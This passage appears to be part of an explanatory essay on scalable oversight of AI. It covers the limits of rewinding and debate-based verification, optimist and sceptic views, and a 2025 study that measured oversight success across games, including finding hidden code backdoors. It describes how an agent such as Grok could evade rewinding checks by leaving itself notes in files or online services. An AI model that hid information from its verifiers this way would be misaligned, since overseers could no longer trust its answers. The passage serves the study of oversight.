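Many answers that people want to check aren't robust. The bus answer has only 12 steps, and a small change in the fuel price reverses it. The method also needs an exact description of the computation, which doesn't exist for the reasoning behind a research proposal or a forecast. And the oracle's answers define what counts as correct, so if the experts who judge the company's records all misread the same law, the proof will confirm a result based on their mistake.

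Rewinding also fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. An agent like Grok, which can write files and use online services, could leave itself a note about earlier questions. The developer would have to restore those files and services too, or block Grok's access to them during the test. xAI controls the machines that run Grok, so it could probably do this, but an outside auditor who uses Grok through the API could not.

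### Whether checking can keep up

Optimists about oversight point out that the overseer doesn't need to be as capable as the model. Splitting the work makes each decision smaller, and a competing AI rewarded for finding errors can do most of the searching, so a person only has to recognise an error when shown one. The theory of debate and rewinding supports this view for large classes of computations, and the overseer's helpers can improve as fast as the models they check.

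Sceptics reply that the theorems rely on conditions that important work often fails to meet. An argument with the wrong framing may have no faulty step, the decisive fact may be in one email out of a million, and helpers that resemble the model may share its errors. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that even judging small, specific claims could one day become too hard for people, and that their method would then stop working.

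In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly oversight weakens. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger model, and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. When the rules favor neither side, a player rated 400 points below the opponent wins about 9% of the time.

They then studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next. Across a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated the following chances of success:

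| Contest | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances of success fell further as the gap grew. Adding steps to the chain helps only up to a point, because one failure can spoil all the later steps. Suppose the rules of a contest favour the overseer by 400 points. A single step across a gap of 400 points then succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100, all four succeed only 52% of the time.

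The percentages come from curves fitted to games between older models, so they don't predict how well anyone could oversee Grok. The differences between the games are more informative, because the same gap in ability left the overseer with a reasonable chance in debate but a poor one at finding hidden backdoors. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that works for one kind of task will work for another.

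For research judgement and forecasts, a developer can at least collect outcomes. If a laboratory funds only the proposals that its AI reviewer recommends, it will never learn whether the rejected ones were better. It could fund a random 5% of the rejected proposals as well and compare the results. This takes years and a lot of money, and the reviewer will have changed by the time the results arrive, but it tests the reviewer against outcomes rather than another opinion.
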